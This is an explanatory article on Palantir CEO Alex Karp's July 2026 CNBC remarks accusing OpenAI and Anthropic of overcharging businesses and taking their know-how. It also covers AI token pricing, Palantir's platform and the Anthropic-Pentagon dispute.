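# Alex Karp's July 2026 attack on OpenAI and Anthropic

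## How businesses buy AI, and where Palantir fits

On 1 July 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, went on television to discuss a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and instead attacked OpenAI and Anthropic. Karp said in CNBC's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026) that businesses were "livid" at paying the two companies for AI that created no value while losing competitive knowledge to them. The interview drew attention because some large customers were already moving to cheaper models. It also drew attention because Palantir, according to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs*, both competes and cooperates with the companies Karp was criticizing.

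OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Karp's remarks about them mostly concern how they charge, who holds the models, and what passes between a customer and a model.

### Tokens and the meter

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters per token, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. The count is approximate because spelling, capital letters and even a leading space can change how a word is split.

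Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, with a lower price for the text they send in (input) than for the text the model generates (output). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which it sells for the hardest technical work, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, it costs about 3 cents to have the model read a 3,000-word contract (roughly 4,000 tokens) and a bit under 2 cents more to have it write a 300-word summary. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Customers pay for these as output but often cannot see them in full, so a one-line reply can cost much more than its length suggests.

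A charge of a few cents per contract seems unlikely to make anyone livid. Large bills tend to come from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call on tools such as a search engine or a database. Each step is normally a new request that must include the history of the task. The billed input therefore includes earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool definitions, according to *Claude Fable 5 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor Apidog. Images also add tokens, according to OpenAI's *Counting tokens*, and Anthropic charges separately for some tools, such as a fee for each web search.

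Suppose an agent's first request holds 5,000 tokens, and each later request resends everything before it plus 1,000 new tokens. Over 20 requests, the agent sends 5,000 + 6,000 + ... + 24,000 = 290,000 input tokens, of which only 24,000 are new. At Fable 5.2's standard price, that input costs $2.32, compared with 4 cents for the first request alone. For long tasks, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of requests.

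Labs charge less for repeated input. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it has kept from a recent request (a "cache read"), and adds 25% to the normal price when it stores the text for five minutes. At these prices, the input for the same 20 steps costs about 30 cents. That is a big saving, but it doesn't reduce the price of output, and it depends on the customer's engineers setting up the cache properly.

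In the Fortune column *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, Kahn (2026) observed that companies worry most about cost when they run the most advanced models as agents. Kahn compared the token to a unit of electricity, which the power company sells at the same price whatever the customer does with it.

### Closed models and open weights

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

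OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, meaning they don't release the weights. A customer's program sends text over the internet to the machines that hold the model and receives text back. The customer gets access to the model without a copy of it, and the seller can change the price or retire the version the customer has built on.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a company can download them, run the model in its own data center and train it further on its own records. The company's prompts need not leave its premises. It pays no charge per token, but it has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, which can easily cost more than per-token fees if its use is light or irregular. It can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, usually by the token, and give up some of the control. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Karp had come on CNBC to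 talk about, are open-weight, as are several Chinese models. Axios reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had kept its AI costs flat by using Chinese open-weight models, and that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had built its latest model on top of one from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

### Three ways to get a model

A large company can contract directly with an AI lab. Anthropic, for instance, sells companies subscriptions for their staff and access billed by usage for their programmers.

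It can also go through a cloud provider, which probably already rents it computers and storage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude Fable 5.2 alongside other models. Most large enterprises reach the labs' models this way, according to Kahn. The lab may still run the model itself. Anthropic lists a fast version of the model that it hosts itself on Microsoft's service, and Google's cloud customers can choose between a version that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. The data terms differ depending on who runs the machines, because that affects who could see the data.

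A company can also get a model inside another firm's software. Cursor used Anthropic's models heavily for a long time, so a programmer who paid Cursor was using Claude indirectly. Palantir also provides models this way. According to Palantir's *AIP architecture*, its customers can use OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, as well as open models such as Meta's Llama, through infrastructure that Palantir manages. They can also plug in a model subscription they already have. A manufacturer may therefore depend on Anthropic every day without having signed anything with it, and some of the companies that complained to Karp about the labs may well have been using the labs' models through Palantir.

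### What Palantir sells

Palantir began in 2003 with software for American intelligence agencies that were hunting terrorists, and later took the same approach to companies whose data was scattered across many systems. According to its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, it had 954 customers at the end of that year and revenue of $4.5 billion, 54% of it from governments and 46% from businesses. The top twenty customers paid an average of $93.9 million each, together about 42% of total revenue. The commercial side has since grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's revenue from American businesses passed its revenue from the US government for the first time, according to *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026).

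All of Palantir's commercial customers use Foundry. (Microsoft's AI service of the same name is a different product.) Foundry pulls in data from a customer's accounting, sales, factory and other systems and cleans it up. It then adds a layer on top of the data, which Palantir calls the Ontology, that maps the customer's objects, rules and permitted actions. An airline's ontology might hold flights, aircraft and crews, and a hospital's might hold patients, beds and nurses' schedules, with each object linked to the others. Palantir's *The Ontology system* compares the objects to nouns and the actions to verbs. For example, "shipment" would be a noun and "change the delivery date" a verb. Permissions determine which people and AI agents may see each object or perform each action.

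AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, was released in 2023 and connects language models to all this. The industry calls this kind of software an application layer. It sits between a model and a business, supplies the data, enforces the permissions and turns the model's answers into actions. Palantir also sells Gotham, for armies and intelligence agencies, and Apollo, which installs and updates the other products wherever the customer runs them.

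Palantir also places its own engineers with the customer, where they sort out the data, build the ontology and fit it to the way people there work. Karp calls this the "forward deployed model" and credits it with much of the company's success. Palantir tells investors that working alongside users also helps it spot opportunities for new products. Learning what to build by watching customers is close to what Karp accuses the labs of doing.

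Palantir does not train its own frontier models, so it relies on other companies' models. It benefits when models are plentiful and interchangeable and its ontology is the part a customer cannot easily replace. In its annual report, Palantir listed its customers' in-house software projects as its main competition, followed by large software companies, government contractors and systems integrators. It did not mention AI labs by name. By July 2026, Axios was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as Palantir's rivals to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI.

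### One late shipment

The restaurant chain Wendy's runs its supply chain on Palantir's software. The system tracks 3,500 trucks, rail cars, ships and barges heading to 34 distribution centers and about 6,450 restaurants, and warns staff of likely shortages, according to PYMNTS's *Palantir Reinvents Wendy’s Supply Chain Network, Walgreens’ Operations*. Palantir's documentation lets us follow a simpler, imaginary case step by step. A planner at a manufacturer learns that a truck will reach a customer two days late, and asks the company's AIP application what to do.

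1. The application puts together a prompt. It contains instructions that the company's developers wrote beforehand, the planner's question and selected details of the delivery from the ontology. The model starts out with nothing else about the company.
2. The model needs to know which orders the delay affects and which warehouses have the goods in stock. It has no connection of its own to the database. It can only output a request to use a tool, and AIP then carries out the request within the planner's permissions, according to Palantir's *Blocks*. If the planner may not see the orders of another region, neither may the model.
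3. AIP adds the results to the prompt and sends it back to the model. This may happen several times, for example if the model calls on the company's forecasting software to estimate arrival times. Every round uses more tokens.
4. The model recommends sending replacement goods from a nearer warehouse and moving the delivery date of the original truck. In most setups this goes to the planner as a proposal, according to Palantir's *Platform overview*, and the planner can first try it out on a copy of the ontology to see what it would do to other orders. A company can also let AIP apply such changes automatically, as Palantir's *AIP Logic* makes clear.
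5. The planner approves. AIP checks that the planner has the right to make this change, enters it in the ontology and, where the company has connected them, passes it on to the systems that run the warehouse and the trucks.

The model does the reasoning, and Palantir supplies nearly everything around it. An example from BTW Media's analysis illustrates the general argument for an application layer. A dashboard can show that a shipment is late, but it can't settle who may change the shipment's priority or whether a contract makes one customer more urgent than another. BTW Media is less confident about upkeep, because departments reorganize and permissions go out of date. If nobody updates the ontology, the model and the planner will act on an outdated picture of the company.

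Karp said on CNBC that the ontology makes a model safe because it "doesn't touch your underlying data". The model can't search the database freely, but the order details retrieved in step 2 of the example do go into the prompt, which is sent to whoever runs the model. If that is a lab or a cloud provider, the customer is relying on a contract for what happens to the text next. Only running the model on the customer's own machines avoids this. Palantir's documentation also warns that the limits on what the model may read do not carry over to what it writes, so a summary could show restricted details to a colleague who isn't allowed to see them unless the company adds further controls.

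### Alpha

In finance, alpha is the return an investment earns above what the market would have paid for the same risk. If a fund earns 12% in a year when the market, adjusted for the fund's risk, returns 9%, its alpha is three percentage points. Investors keep their methods secret because alpha tends to shrink once others copy the method behind it.

Karp borrows the word "alpha" for the knowledge that gives any business its edge. Kahn also reads it as know-how. For the manufacturer with the late truck, it would include knowing which customers will put up with a delay, which part can stand in for another and how much slack to leave in the schedule. Much of this never appears in a patent or a contract, but it does end up in an ontology, and pieces of it then go into prompts. Karp fears, or says his customers fear, that a lab could collect enough of it to enter their business or sell the same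 competence to their competitors. Unlike a fund, which can calculate its alpha, a manufacturer has no figure for its know-how, so it would have trouble telling whether any had leaked.

According to a machine-made transcript, Karp said on CNBC that the labs were stealing "the weights in alpha" of a business; he presumably said "weights and alpha". Taken literally, the claim is odd because a company that rents a closed model has no weights of its own to lose, though it could apply to a company that has trained or adapted a model itself. Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* offers a looser reading, in which the phrase covers a customer's business processes, data and the connections within that data.

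## From partner to critic: Palantir and the AI labs before July 2026

On 7 November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business announced a partnership to supply Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. This was some twenty months before Karp accused Anthropic of taking its customers' competitive knowledge. The military came to use Claude mainly through Palantir, which was caught between the Pentagon and Anthropic when they fell out early in 2026.

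### Claude on classified networks

Government users can run an AI model on classified material only inside a computing environment that the government has approved for it, and few companies have one. Palantir had one at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret. It hosted Claude 3 and 3.5 there with Amazon's support and connected them to AIP. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

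Most of the uses the partners listed for Claude were desk work, such as sifting large amounts of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions under time pressure. They did not announce a price, a duration or any limits on military use.

Palantir also praised what Claude had done for businesses. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents running on AIP and Claude, cutting a two-week process to three hours. Palantir was selling one of the products involved and did not name the insurer. Still, the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs' models create no value, unless AIP deserves most of the credit, which is roughly what Karp later argued.

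Palantir and Anthropic expanded their partnership in April 2025. Palantir announced that Anthropic planned to use Palantir's FedStart service to offer the Claude application to millions of federal employees for sensitive but unclassified work. FedStart lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's approved environment, which spares them much of the work of getting approval for their own.

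Anthropic also began to deal directly with the Pentagon. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes with models adapted to the Pentagon's data. Anthropic had already built Claude Gov models for national security agencies, but it still named Palantir as a partner that had integrated Claude into missions on classified networks. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, March 2026) described Palantir as the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude.

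### "All lawful purposes"

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all signed contracts containing restrictions that the department was negotiating to remove, according to Gioino (2026) in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*.

Anthropic held on to two exceptions. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. One exception was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack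 targets with no human involved. Amodei thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but he considered current models too unreliable to run them.

The two sides disagree about what started the quarrel. In one account, Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, alleged that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its models in the mission to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Palantir had told the department about the question. Mathews reported that Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir and other partners.

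In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump said the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, Hegseth said he was designating it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

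Amodei had written that the government reserved the security risk label for U.S. adversaries and had never before applied it to an American company. He had also pointed out that the Pentagon's threats contradicted each other. It had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, but also to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

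The scope of the designation mattered a lot to Palantir. Anthropic read it narrowly. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of a Pentagon contract and did not affect a contractor's other business with Anthropic. But Hegseth had gone further, ordering military contractors not to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that order would have forced Palantir to stop offering Claude to hospitals and manufacturers too.

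Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. On 27 August, Lin struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

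In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

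Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon signed agreements on 1 May with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks, as reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). As of September, it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

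### Palantir in the middle

"We are legitimately still in the middle of all this," Karp told Mathews on 12 March, at a conference for Palantir's AIP customers. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude.)

Gioino judged the dispute a direct threat to Palantir's operations. AIP depends on plugging the best available models into military and intelligence work, and Claude was among the most capable. The Pentagon had confirmed that Claude was key to its preparations for the American and Israeli strike on Iran. If Palantir lost Claude, it would have to rebuild parts of its platform around other models mid-contract, which would be expensive and would embarrass a company that sells reliability.

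Palantir had some protection. AIP already worked with models from several labs, the removal order allowed up to 180 days, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover. But when a model is replaced, engineers have to test whether the new one follows the same instructions, calls the right tools and makes only tolerable mistakes. The change mattered to Palantir's business because governments provided more than half of its revenue in 2025.

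The dispute also supports Palantir's sales argument. A customer that relies entirely on one lab's model is more exposed to a quarrel between that lab and the government than a customer whose software can switch models. Palantir sold such software but was itself exposed to the dispute.

Karp mostly took the Pentagon's side. At a summit held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in early March, he warned that AI companies were inviting the government to nationalize their technology. He said they could not take away people's white-collar jobs and also "screw the military". He used a slur for anyone in Silicon Valley who failed to see where this would lead, and predicted that left and right would both end up supporting a state takeover of the industry. Karp spoke of "our technology" and "our industry", so he evidently thought Palantir was at risk too.

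In the interview with Mathews a week or so later, Karp was more measured. He favored limits on how domestic agencies use AI and suggested that Silicon Valley form a consortium to set them. He wanted "wide license" for the military, arguing that China, Russia and Iran would build such weapons anyway. He said he would support very heavy legal constraints if they would not. He also said the Pentagon had no plans to use these products on Americans.

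That assurance doesn't fully address Anthropic's objection. Amodei was worried about what a contract would permit, and a department can change its plans after signing. If the Pentagon really had no interest in domestic surveillance, accepting that exception would hardly have limited it. The disagreement seems to have been more about whether a supplier may set such terms at all. Karp thought a supplier to the military may not, and Palantir has practical reasons to agree with him because its software runs other companies' models in wartime.

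### June: Karp warns the labs' customers

By June Karp's criticism had shifted to the labs' effect on businesses. At a Palantir event outside San Francisco in the first week of the month, he told customers that they would go to an AI lab and "learn that they don't care about you at all". He said they would go home "feeling poorer and less safe", pay a lot for tokens and struggle to understand how the product helped them. Bratton (2026) reported the remarks in *Palantir CEO Pounces On Anthropic Spending Backlash* for The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to Bratton.

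Executives at Uber, ServiceNow and Snowflake had publicly worried about runaway AI costs. Uber's chief technology officer said the company used up its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year as its use of Anthropic's coding tool surged. Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, described an "explosion" of customers worried about token costs in the six weeks after that news.

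Customers could take Karp's advice and keep using the labs' models. The applications that Palantir's engineers build can run on those models, and they show the customer how much each model costs for each task. Karp said the customer gets to "own the means of production". At its own event, Palantir put a satisfied customer on stage, an executive at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, who said that an application built with Palantir drafts documents for private fundraising deals in minutes instead of days. Other customers had complained to Bratton that Palantir is too expensive, at tens of millions of dollars a year for a large company. A customer who takes Karp's advice pays Palantir on top of paying for tokens in some form, so the software has to save or earn enough to cover its price.

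Bratton also noted that Anthropic projected revenue of $11 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone, while Palantir projected about $7.7 billion for the whole year. Whatever businesses were telling Karp, they were evidently still buying heavily from Anthropic.

On 10 June, Karp told CNBC's Sara Eisen in an interview at Palantir that customers were "fed up because this doesn't work", referring to the labs' technology, according to CEOInterviews.AI's transcript *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026). He acknowledged that Palantir benefited from the problem, saying, "That drives our commercial business."

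In the same interview, Karp called language models "very valuable" when used in Maven, Palantir's battlefield platform. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that a model is worth little without the right software around it. He singled out the ontology and on-premises software that keeps customers in control of their data, both of which Palantir sells.

Karp was ruder about the labs' attempts to do this work themselves. According to Business Insider's *Palantir CEO says AI companies 'don't understand how unlikeable they are'* (2026), he called the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to help businesses use its models, a "complete farce" and an attempt to "replicate Palantir". He said the labs' products were very expensive and did not work the way customers expected. He thought the labs felt no need to solve a customer's problem today because they believed a later model would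 solve it, an attitude he called "largely religious". But he also said that he had had some of the best conversations of his business life with Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that Amodei "believes what he's saying".

Karp also returned to nationalization. In March he had stressed the labs' refusal to serve the military on its own terms, but now he stressed inequality. He told Eisen that AI would create enormous wealth, mostly for people who are already rich, and that voters would not accept this. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public take 50% equity stakes in the AI companies, and Karp predicted that within two years people would think 50% was too little.

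He had made a similar point on the talk show TBPN the week before. Executives who boast that AI let them fire two-thirds of their workers "might as well just go sign up for the Bernie Sanders manifesto", he said there, according to Fore (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*. Fore noted an awkward fact. In August 2025 Karp had said that Palantir aimed to multiply its revenue by ten while shrinking from 4,100 employees to 3,600. (It had grown to 4,429 by its next annual report.)

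### Two models withdrawn, and an essay from Microsoft

On 12 June, two days after that interview, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may sell or send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, the day of Karp's attack. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) groups the forced withdrawal with OpenAI's decision to initially limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and with a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

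Karp complained on 1 July about labs that sell their models as "dangerous". Axios noted that American companies were then turning to cheaper Chinese models, just as the administration was blocking access to some of the best American ones.

The withdrawal gave businesses another reason to worry about closed models, besides price and stolen knowledge. Anyone who had built on either of the two models had to find a substitute for almost three weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines could not have lost it this way, because no outsider could have switched it off. The withdrawal supports the case for owning weights more than it supports Karp's case against the labs, since the government ordered it and Anthropic had to comply.

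On 14 June, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay about who keeps the value that AI creates, according to The Stack. He warned that companies in every sector could end up "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". Battelle (2026), in *Who Stole My Alpha?*, found the same argument in Karp's July interview and wrote that both men were exploiting companies' fear of exposing their secrets in order to build their own businesses. Like Palantir, Microsoft is an intermediary, so it gains if customers avoid dealing with the labs directly.

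Even so, Nadella's essay makes it harder to dismiss the worry as a Palantir sales pitch. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and offers Anthropic's models on its cloud, so it had something to lose by alarming the labs' customers. Battelle objected that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others had spent 25 years absorbing the profits of whole industries in much the same way. He thought this time was different because the data at stake belonged to large companies, which have the power to refuse.

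### What Karp added on 1 July

Much of the July interview repeated what Karp had said in June, in stronger words. He had described businesses as "fed up" and now called them "livid". In June he had told customers that it would be hard to see how their tokens helped them, and in July he said the tokens created no value. He now called the high prices a "wealth tax" on business, as SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview* (2026) reported. His complaint that the labs cared more about building stronger models than about their customers' problems had barely changed.

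Karp's accusation of theft in July went further than the earlier criticism. In his reported June remarks, he described the labs as expensive, indifferent and bad at putting their models to work. He also said that customers would feel "less safe" and should keep control of their data, which hinted at a danger without accusing anyone. Nadella came closer to an accusation when he spoke of models that "eat everything they see", but he was describing where the industry might end up. According to Tom's Hardware, Karp said on 1 July that the labs were already siphoning off their customers' valuable information, and he named OpenAI and Anthropic.

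## What Karp said on CNBC on 1 July 2026

Karp went on *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning business program, to talk about Palantir's expanded partnership with Nvidia. Co-anchors Andrew Ross Sorkin and Becky Quick questioned him, joined by Seema Mody, who covers Palantir for the channel. The conversation lasted about 20 minutes, and CNBC put about the first seven on YouTube. Most of the lines people later quoted come from that clip.

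CEOInterviews.AI's machine-made transcript of the clip, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says 'something has gone completely wrong'* (2026), contains some obvious errors, such as "fake deploy code" where Gilmour (2026), in *‘You Sound Pretty Angry’*, has "fake deploy co", short for deployment company. Gilmour is almost certainly right, since Karp had called the OpenAI Deployment Company a farce three weeks earlier. PC Gamer's *'Something has gone completely wrong'* misquotes "the alpha of that business" as "the alphabet business", which wrongly suggests that Karp mentioned Google's parent company. The full interview was not on YouTube when PC Gamer wrote about it, so the wording of the last 13 minutes comes from the passages reporters chose to quote.

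### "This is reporting"

Karp began by promising to be "more adult" than usual. He said the Nvidia partnership had come out of questions about who controls a model, its weights and the value of a customer's business. He then joked that saying Palantir's clients were unhappy with the labs was like saying he was welcome on the Berkeley faculty.

When a host asked him to explain, Karp said everyone technical now sees large language models as a "critical resource". But he thought a factory, an army or a regulated business needs an application layer, which Palantir sells, to get value from them. He then described what he called the basic view among American enterprises: "I'm going to get no value and they're going to get my IP."

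Before saying this, Karp mentioned "Sam and Dario", meaning Altman and Amodei, said there was nothing more fun than debating Amodei in private, and denied that he was "throwing shade" at them. Sorkin told him it sounded like shade. "No, no, no, this is reporting," Karp said. In the clip, he uses only the two first names and "frontier labs", never "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", but nobody seems to have doubted which companies he meant.

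Karp made his harshest statements in the voice of his customers, saying "I" when he meant a chief executive who buys AI. He said at least twice in the clip that tokens create no value, both times speaking as a customer. Later in the interview, according to Axios, he said that chief executives were telling him in private that they got "no value" and were "tired of" it. His own stated view was milder. He said that a model is worth a lot with the right software around it and that the labs had oversold it.

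The evidence he offered was these private conversations. He didn't name a customer, describe a failed project or give a figure for money wasted. He explained the silence by saying that many executives don't want to speak in public and leave it to "the neurodivergent, crazy person that apparently is on drugs", by which he meant himself. (He added that drugs were the one thing he doesn't do. SiliconANGLE took the remark as an allegation about people in Silicon Valley, which it wasn't.)

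He was also inconsistent about how many businesses he was speaking for. He referred to "every single enterprise in this country" and, a few seconds later, to every single enterprise he deals with, which is a far smaller group. Palantir had fewer than a thousand customers at its last annual count. A company that pays Palantir millions of dollars to make AI models useful has probably found them hard to use without help, so Karp would hear a lot of complaints even if most businesses were content.

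The customer's line begins, oddly, with a plan to "chillax" and waste time with tokens. Quartz (2026) read this as resignation, with businesses expecting to burn through tokens, get nothing and hand over their intellectual property anyway. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Calls Drugs ‘The One Thing I Don’t Do’*, wrote that it was unclear how this would be the AI companies' fault. Karp seems to use "chillax" for any kind of complacency. Business Insider reported that in June he described AI leaders as "chillaxing over their latte", and later in the July clip he applied the word to companies that grow while losing money. Quartz is therefore probably right, although the phrase puts some of the blame on the customer.

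Karp admitted his financial interest straight after the exchange with Sorkin. He started a sentence about acting against his own interest, abandoned it, and said, "I'm profiting from this, right?" The abandoned sentence may have been about warning the labs himself, which would fit his claim in June that he had told AI companies to their faces that they were unlikeable. Viewers knew within three minutes that he made money from the complaints he was passing on.

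### "Stealing the weights and alpha"

Karp's accusation about intellectual property became more serious as the clip went on. About two minutes in, the imagined customer expected the labs to "get my IP". About a minute later, the customer asked why a lab should have access to a company's data if it was going to build the company's alpha, its competitive know-how. By the seventh minute, the accusation was that the labs were already stealing: "These people are stealing the weights and alpha of my business."

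In all three lines, Karp was speaking as a customer would. When he spoke for himself, he mostly talked about risk. He said Palantir could bring an open model up to the level of a frontier one "without the risk of transferring the alpha of your business to another", and that the ontology stops a language model from caching a customer's data and replicating its business. He more bluntly described the "fake deploy co" as transferring alpha to a third party, though he was still listing what customers do not want.

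Tom's Hardware reported the accusation of theft as Karp's own, but he attributed it to his customers. That doesn't excuse him much, since he repeated the charge on national television without any sign of doubt and then used it to argue for his product. It also affects what would count as proof. A survey could show that executives believe the labs steal from them, and Karp's account of what his customers say would then be accurate even if their belief were false.

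For the theft itself he offered no evidence in the clip. He didn't mention a leaked document, a lab product that copied a customer's methods or a contract that allowed such copying. He also ran together three things that a lab might do:

- **Keep the data.** A provider may store prompts for a few minutes or for much longer. Stored text can leak, but storing it does not teach the model anything.
- **Train on the data.** The provider uses customers' prompts to improve the next model, and some of what one customer knows may then help its competitors. Tom's Hardware took this to be Karp's meaning, explaining that better models require new information and that the labs were "double-dipping" by charging customers while learning from them.
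- **Enter the customer's business.** A lab could do this without training on a single prompt, simply by noticing which uses of its model customers pay most for.

An executive could be right to worry about one of these and wrong about the other two. The word "stealing" covers all three, and Karp, in his remark about caching, treats the first as though it led directly to the third.

### The questions for a provider

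Karp was more careful when he said what should happen next. The industry had to rebuild trust, he argued, and that required letting everyone "ask and answer basic questions". He gave some of the questions then and others a couple of minutes later:

- Who owns the data?
- Where does the provider cache it?
- Are the prompts secure?
- Does any of this pass to the provider, and does the provider keep it?
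- Is the provider going to enter the customer's business?
- Who controls the weights?

A contract can settle who owns the data, and the customer can sue if the provider breaks it. Without an audit, a customer can rarely check where the provider's systems cache data or whether the prompts are secure. A promise not to enter the customer's business would restrict the provider's future strategy, and a company that sells a general-purpose technology might well refuse to make that promise to every industry it serves. As for the last question, the lab controls the weights of any closed model.

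Karp still accepted that businesses could use closed models. After saying that Palantir could get an open model to frontier level, he added that "you could do this with a frontier closed model too", as long as the customer got answers about whether the lab keeps the data and whether it will enter the customer's business. InternetUA's *Щось пішло зовсім не так* (2026) reported the same concession, but described the condition as a demand for a firm guarantee on both points. Karp could hardly have said otherwise, since Palantir's own platform offers GPT and Claude, and in the same interview he described his products as "completely agnostic" about which model a customer uses.

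The concession makes the attack much narrower than it sounded. If a lab can make its closed model acceptable by answering questions, the problem is the terms on which it sells the model, and it could change those without publishing any weights. Karp didn't say what sort of answer would satisfy him, or whether he would accept a contract or an outside audit. A bare assurance would not be enough, since he dismissed as "B.S." the Silicon Valley attitude of "you can trust me because I never lied", according to Tom's Hardware.

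The same questions apply to Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says it doesn't train models or use customer data to retrain other companies' models. But Karp also criticized services that rely on third parties, because the third party might not have the same contractual duties as the service. A customer who uses Claude through Palantir's AIP is relying on a third party in this way, and needs answers from both Palantir and whoever runs the model.

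### Thirty percent of a billion dollars

Karp then made an argument of his own that did not involve customers. He said that if he could make someone $1 billion tomorrow, he would offer to do it and ask for 30%. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked.

In his example, the seller would collect $300 million and the customer would keep $700 million. Both would be happy, and the seller would earn far more than it could by selling tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard price, a customer would have to buy 7.5 trillion output tokens to spend $300 million. Karp implied that since the labs sell tokens anyway, they must not believe their product makes customers that much money.

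Karp needed no inside knowledge for this, because the labs publish their prices. But sellers of valuable things often don't charge a share of the gain, and his argument assumes that they usually do. Kahn's comparison with electricity is one reply, since a steel mill would earn nothing without power, yet it pays by the kilowatt-hour.

When a host asked how soon his open model could compete with the frontier, Karp gave no date. He said value came from "the model plus an application layer plus compute", a claim he described as "slightly true, but slightly self-centered". If all three are necessary, it is also hard to say how much of a $1 billion gain is due to the model. The lab, Palantir and the chip supplier could each ask for 30%, leaving $100 million for the customer, whose staff and data also contributed.

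He then turned to the labs' finances. He said the only two parts of the industry that make money are computing, which is Nvidia's business, and the application layer "called ontology", which is Palantir's. The rest, he said, grow while losing money because "the client refuses to pay the true cost". He told the hosts to "just look at our financials", the closest he came in the clip to citing evidence they could check. Palantir's accounts can show that Palantir is profitable, but not whether other companies' customers get value from tokens.

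Karp has also complained, Axios reported, that the labs charge too much. A price can be too high for the buyer and still not cover the seller's costs if the product is worth less to the buyer than it costs to make. For example, if a batch of tokens costs a lab $10 to supply, sells for $7 and saves the customer $5 of work, the customer overpays by $2 and the lab loses $3. Karp may see much of the market this way, though he gave no numbers to support it.

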